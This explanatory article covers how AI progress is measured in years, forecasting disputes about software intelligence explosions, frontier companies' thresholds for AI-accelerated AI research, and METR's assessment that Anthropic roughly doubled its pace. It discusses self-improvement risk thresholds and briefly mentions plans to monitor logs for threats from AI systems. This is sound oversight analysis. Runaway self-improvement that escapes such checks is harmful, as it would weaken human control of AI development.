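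That difference comes from a disagreement about how to count new abilities. Davidson doubles r to account for them, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. If old AI methods have similar limits, no amount of extra compute would let them match new methods, and measuring how much compute is saved on old tasks would miss much of the progress.

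Forecasters also disagree about how much software can improve in total. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, has a default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, or four OOMs. Davidson's 2023 model has a default limit of twelve OOMs. Ten years of progress at tenfold growth a year is ten OOMs, so under GATE's default limit, software alone could not produce it, however fast researchers worked.

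Another dispute concerns algorithms that help more as training runs grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these algorithms weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows only about 1.5-fold in three months, so the added scale can't inflate the measured gain by much. If he is right, halving r to allow for this effect would be far too large a correction. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

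Forecasters can agree on the length of a year of AI progress and still disagree about how much ability it adds. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the November AI Futures model adds 3 SDs of research taste for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Greenblatt's rates give 1.4 SDs of overall ability for a year in which effective compute grows 15-fold. If effective compute grew by two OOMs in 2025, his rate per OOM would give 2.4 SDs, so more compute growth in the baseline year could account for much of the difference.

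ronbodkin's own disagreement with the model doesn't depend on the baseline. In a variant of it, AI's judgement about which small experiments will work at scale still improves by 3 SDs a year, but its judgement about whether a measured gain has real value improves by only 0.5, because that is much harder to check. This delays AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every task from June 2027 to February 2029.

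## How do AI companies use the unit in safety thresholds, and has one been reached?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures AI progress in years in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. This voluntary framework lists developments that call for stronger precautions, including AI research that makes AI progress twice as fast as it used to be. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

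### A thousandfold in a year

Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The lower level covered AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level covered AI that could dramatically accelerate growth in effective compute.

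The 2025 versions quantified the higher level. Anthropic would count it as reached if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, which makes 1,225-fold over two years, and rounded this to about 1,000-fold.

At Forethought's baseline of tenfold growth a year, the same thousandfold growth is three years of progress, so a company growing at that rate would have had to triple its pace, not double it, to reach Anthropic's threshold. Forethought's "three years in one" is still harder to achieve because the whole gain has to come from software, while Anthropic also counted growth in hardware. If training compute grew fivefold as usual, software would have to supply only the remaining 200-fold growth to reach Anthropic's threshold.

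Anthropic also used effective compute to schedule its safety tests. From October 2024, it planned a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than five months. If it grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months.

### Progress or productivity

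In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower level because it couldn't yet automate entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy, and version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

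Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic specified the first meaning. It called the change a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, but the two interpretations set very different thresholds.

Suppose AI lets every researcher work twice as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. If software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware keeps growing as usual, AI as a whole then makes about 1.2 years of progress in one year.

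Cotra works through the same steps in reverse. To double the overall pace without faster growth in hardware, software has to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Squaring that range gives a four- to ninefold increase in research labour.

Even that wouldn't sustain the faster pace for long, because researchers would use up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months of doubled progress, keeping up the pace would take about a tenfold increase in labour. She means that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, not that there would be ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about twelvefold. If they are even roughly right, their productivity had doubled well before the company had to decide whether progress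 had doubled.

### The wording behind the November statement

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was the basis for Anthropic's November statement. It no longer names any calendar years. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with two others and requires it to be twice as fast as both:

**threshold pace = 2 × the faster of (the pace expected without significant AI help, the fastest sustained pace seen without it)**

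"Sustained" means lasting for at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Using two comparisons settles a case raised in discussions of the policy. If progress without AI's help slowed to half its old pace, perhaps because a company could no longer buy enough chips, and AI doubled that slower pace, progress would be twice as fast as expected without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met, because the factors slowing progress could keep offsetting AI's contribution. It says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this has been difficult to define.

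A footnote gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, less than a tenth of the thousandfold figure in the 2025 policy. Anthropic doesn't say that ninefold is its actual estimate, so the policy now defines doubling but there is no published figure for the baseline rate.

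Anthropic would also meet the threshold, regardless of any measurement of pace, if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures progress in generations of models. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, self-improvement becomes a critical risk if AI produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. For example, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 would have to take only about four weeks. A model that outperforms human research scientists would also meet the threshold.

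Google DeepMind's wording is less specific. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying a multiple of those rates or a time period.

| Company and version | What has to speed up | Required pace | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Growth in effective training compute | 2 times | Average of 2018–2024 |
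| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI capabilities as a whole | 2 times | The faster of two paces without significant AI help |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Arrival of new model generations | 5 times, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |

OpenAI's threshold requires a much faster pace than Anthropic's but not necessarily much more progress. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. The 2024 baseline also makes the threshold harder to reach, because Epoch AI's index of capabilities began rising about twice as fast that spring. Counting generations avoids the need to estimate effective compute, but a generation has no fixed size, and OpenAI decides when to give a model a new name.

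### How METR tested Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's is the only one of these thresholds that an outside group has publicly tested using internal company data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

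METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

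The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The second trend rises 1.9 times as fast as the first, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as they would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

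The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst treats the data:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| A single jump followed by a steeper trend | 1.63 times |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when it includes other developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

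The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which dprkay redrew METR's graph with Claude's help. dprkay suspected that much of the gain was a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a moderately steeper trend also fits the points well. This matters for a forecast because a company can't repeat such a jump every year. dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed models on the graph was a Mythos model, so 1.63 is only a rough alternative.

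### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It is much less certain of its guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

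The most developed alternative explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a known method. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, with its first reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their doubling came in late 2025 and looks much like OpenAI's acceleration, with a sudden change of slope and steady progress before and after.

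Hardly anyone credited AI assistance for OpenAI's doubling, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If Anthropic was catching up with the same method, AI assistance may not be needed to explain its doubling either. The industry's leading edge hasn't sped up twice, as it would have if Anthropic had added a second doubling to OpenAI's.

This explanation fits the public scores, including the 1.4 that METR found with all developers' models. But it conflicts with METR's judgement about why progress was still fast in October 2026, and METR based that judgement on evidence Anthropic didn't let it publish. The explanation and METR's judgement can both be partly right, since METR accepts that other factors mattered at first.

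Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He still considers the finding strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion after that. A large increase in research labour has sped up progress, and a shortage of compute has not cancelled the gain. This rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow progress later.

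Anthropic's condition that the trend should lead to even faster progress is easier to meet than Davidson's idea of an explosion, because the policy doesn't require progress to keep accelerating with hardware fixed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Anthropic's condition over that period but is little evidence of what would happen once AI had automated everything.

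### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

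Readers can examine the 1.9 figure but not the reasons for the 80% figure. The missing evidence includes intermediate measures of research, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

More access wouldn't have removed all the doubt. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. The test scores may also not reflect progress in open-ended work, because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests, and most of the tests have clear answers.

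METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

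### METR's baseline is not the policy's

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7 and 4 models, so it is long enough to count as sustained progress under the policy. But it isn't necessarily a period without significant AI help, or the fastest such period, and it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would be moving now without AI.

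METR's estimate would be too low for the policy's purposes if AI had already sped up progress during the earlier period. Researchers were using AI to write code by 2025. If that made overall progress even 10% faster than it would otherwise have been, the current pace would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1 times the unassisted pace, which is above the threshold.

By contrast, the requirement to use the fastest unassisted period makes the speed-up look smaller. The policy refers to the fastest progress Anthropic has "observed" but does not specify whether this includes progress at other companies. If it does, OpenAI's first reasoning models might belong in the comparison, which would make Anthropic's speed-up look smaller still.

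Comparing progress with the pace expected without AI makes the threshold even harder to reach. If other factors caused a fifth of the acceleration, Anthropic would now be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. Lifland and colleagues therefore put the speedup from AI alone below two, at 1.7. On METR's central figures, Anthropic has nearly doubled its past pace but is well short of doubling the pace expected without AI.

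This comparison takes the policy's wording literally. Anthropic separately requires only that much of the doubling plausibly come from automation, which would be almost unnecessary if progress already had to be twice the pace expected without AI. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the threshold mentions the comparison with the fastest past pace and the automation condition, but not the comparison with the expected pace.

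The policy's old baseline would have set yet another test. If effective compute grew tenfold a year between March 2024 and October 2025, double that pace is 100-fold a year, a tenth of the thousandfold in the 2025 policy. If it grew 28-fold a year, as Lifland estimated in May 2025, double the pace is 784-fold, which is close to the 2025 figure. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might help settle which rate is right, but those estimates are redacted.

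### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it considers its models. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version and thought the public one understated the acceleration.

In the private version, Anthropic came closer to saying the threshold had been met. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

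The public statement was accurate, since the estimated speed-up of 1.97 was less than two. But the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap, and readers of the public report couldn't tell how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models covered by the report, which were those Anthropic had on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

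METR had criticised the previous risk report, from February, more severely. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By August the disagreement had narrowed to whether a measured speed-up was just below or just above two.

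### Met on expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of those documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

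The day before, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers only this model, while the later statement is about where the company expects its research to go.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company may either "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Including expectations makes sense because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research that produced it. If the pace doubled and Anthropic waited a year to confirm it, two years' worth of progress at the old pace would occur before the company made a decision.

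But outsiders can check a forecast much less easily than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The policy also sets no time limit, so the expected doubling could be next month or several years away. The evidence readers would need most is in the forecasts, which are redacted.

Because Anthropic relied on expectations, the mismatch between baselines also matters less to its decision. METR's estimate of 1.9 doesn't have to reach the threshold if Anthropic expects the pace to keep rising. For the same reason, the announcement doesn't confirm that AI has already brought two years of progress in one. METR's estimate is consistent with a doubling of the 2024 and 2025 pace, but also with a speed-up of 1.5 times.

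### What meeting the threshold requires

Anthropic's policy lists precautions the company plans to take on reaching the threshold, but doesn't require it to stop training models. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats from both people and AI systems. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and improve its internal attempts to break its own safeguards. Anthropic recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

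Some of Anthropic's firmer commitments depend on having a "highly capable" model, which its policy defines as one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It isn't clear that this requirement applies yet, because Anthropic's announcement is based on future models and the company doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold.

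A commitment to delay development could apply sooner, because it also covers highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". Anthropic would then delay development until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make the same argument. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications.
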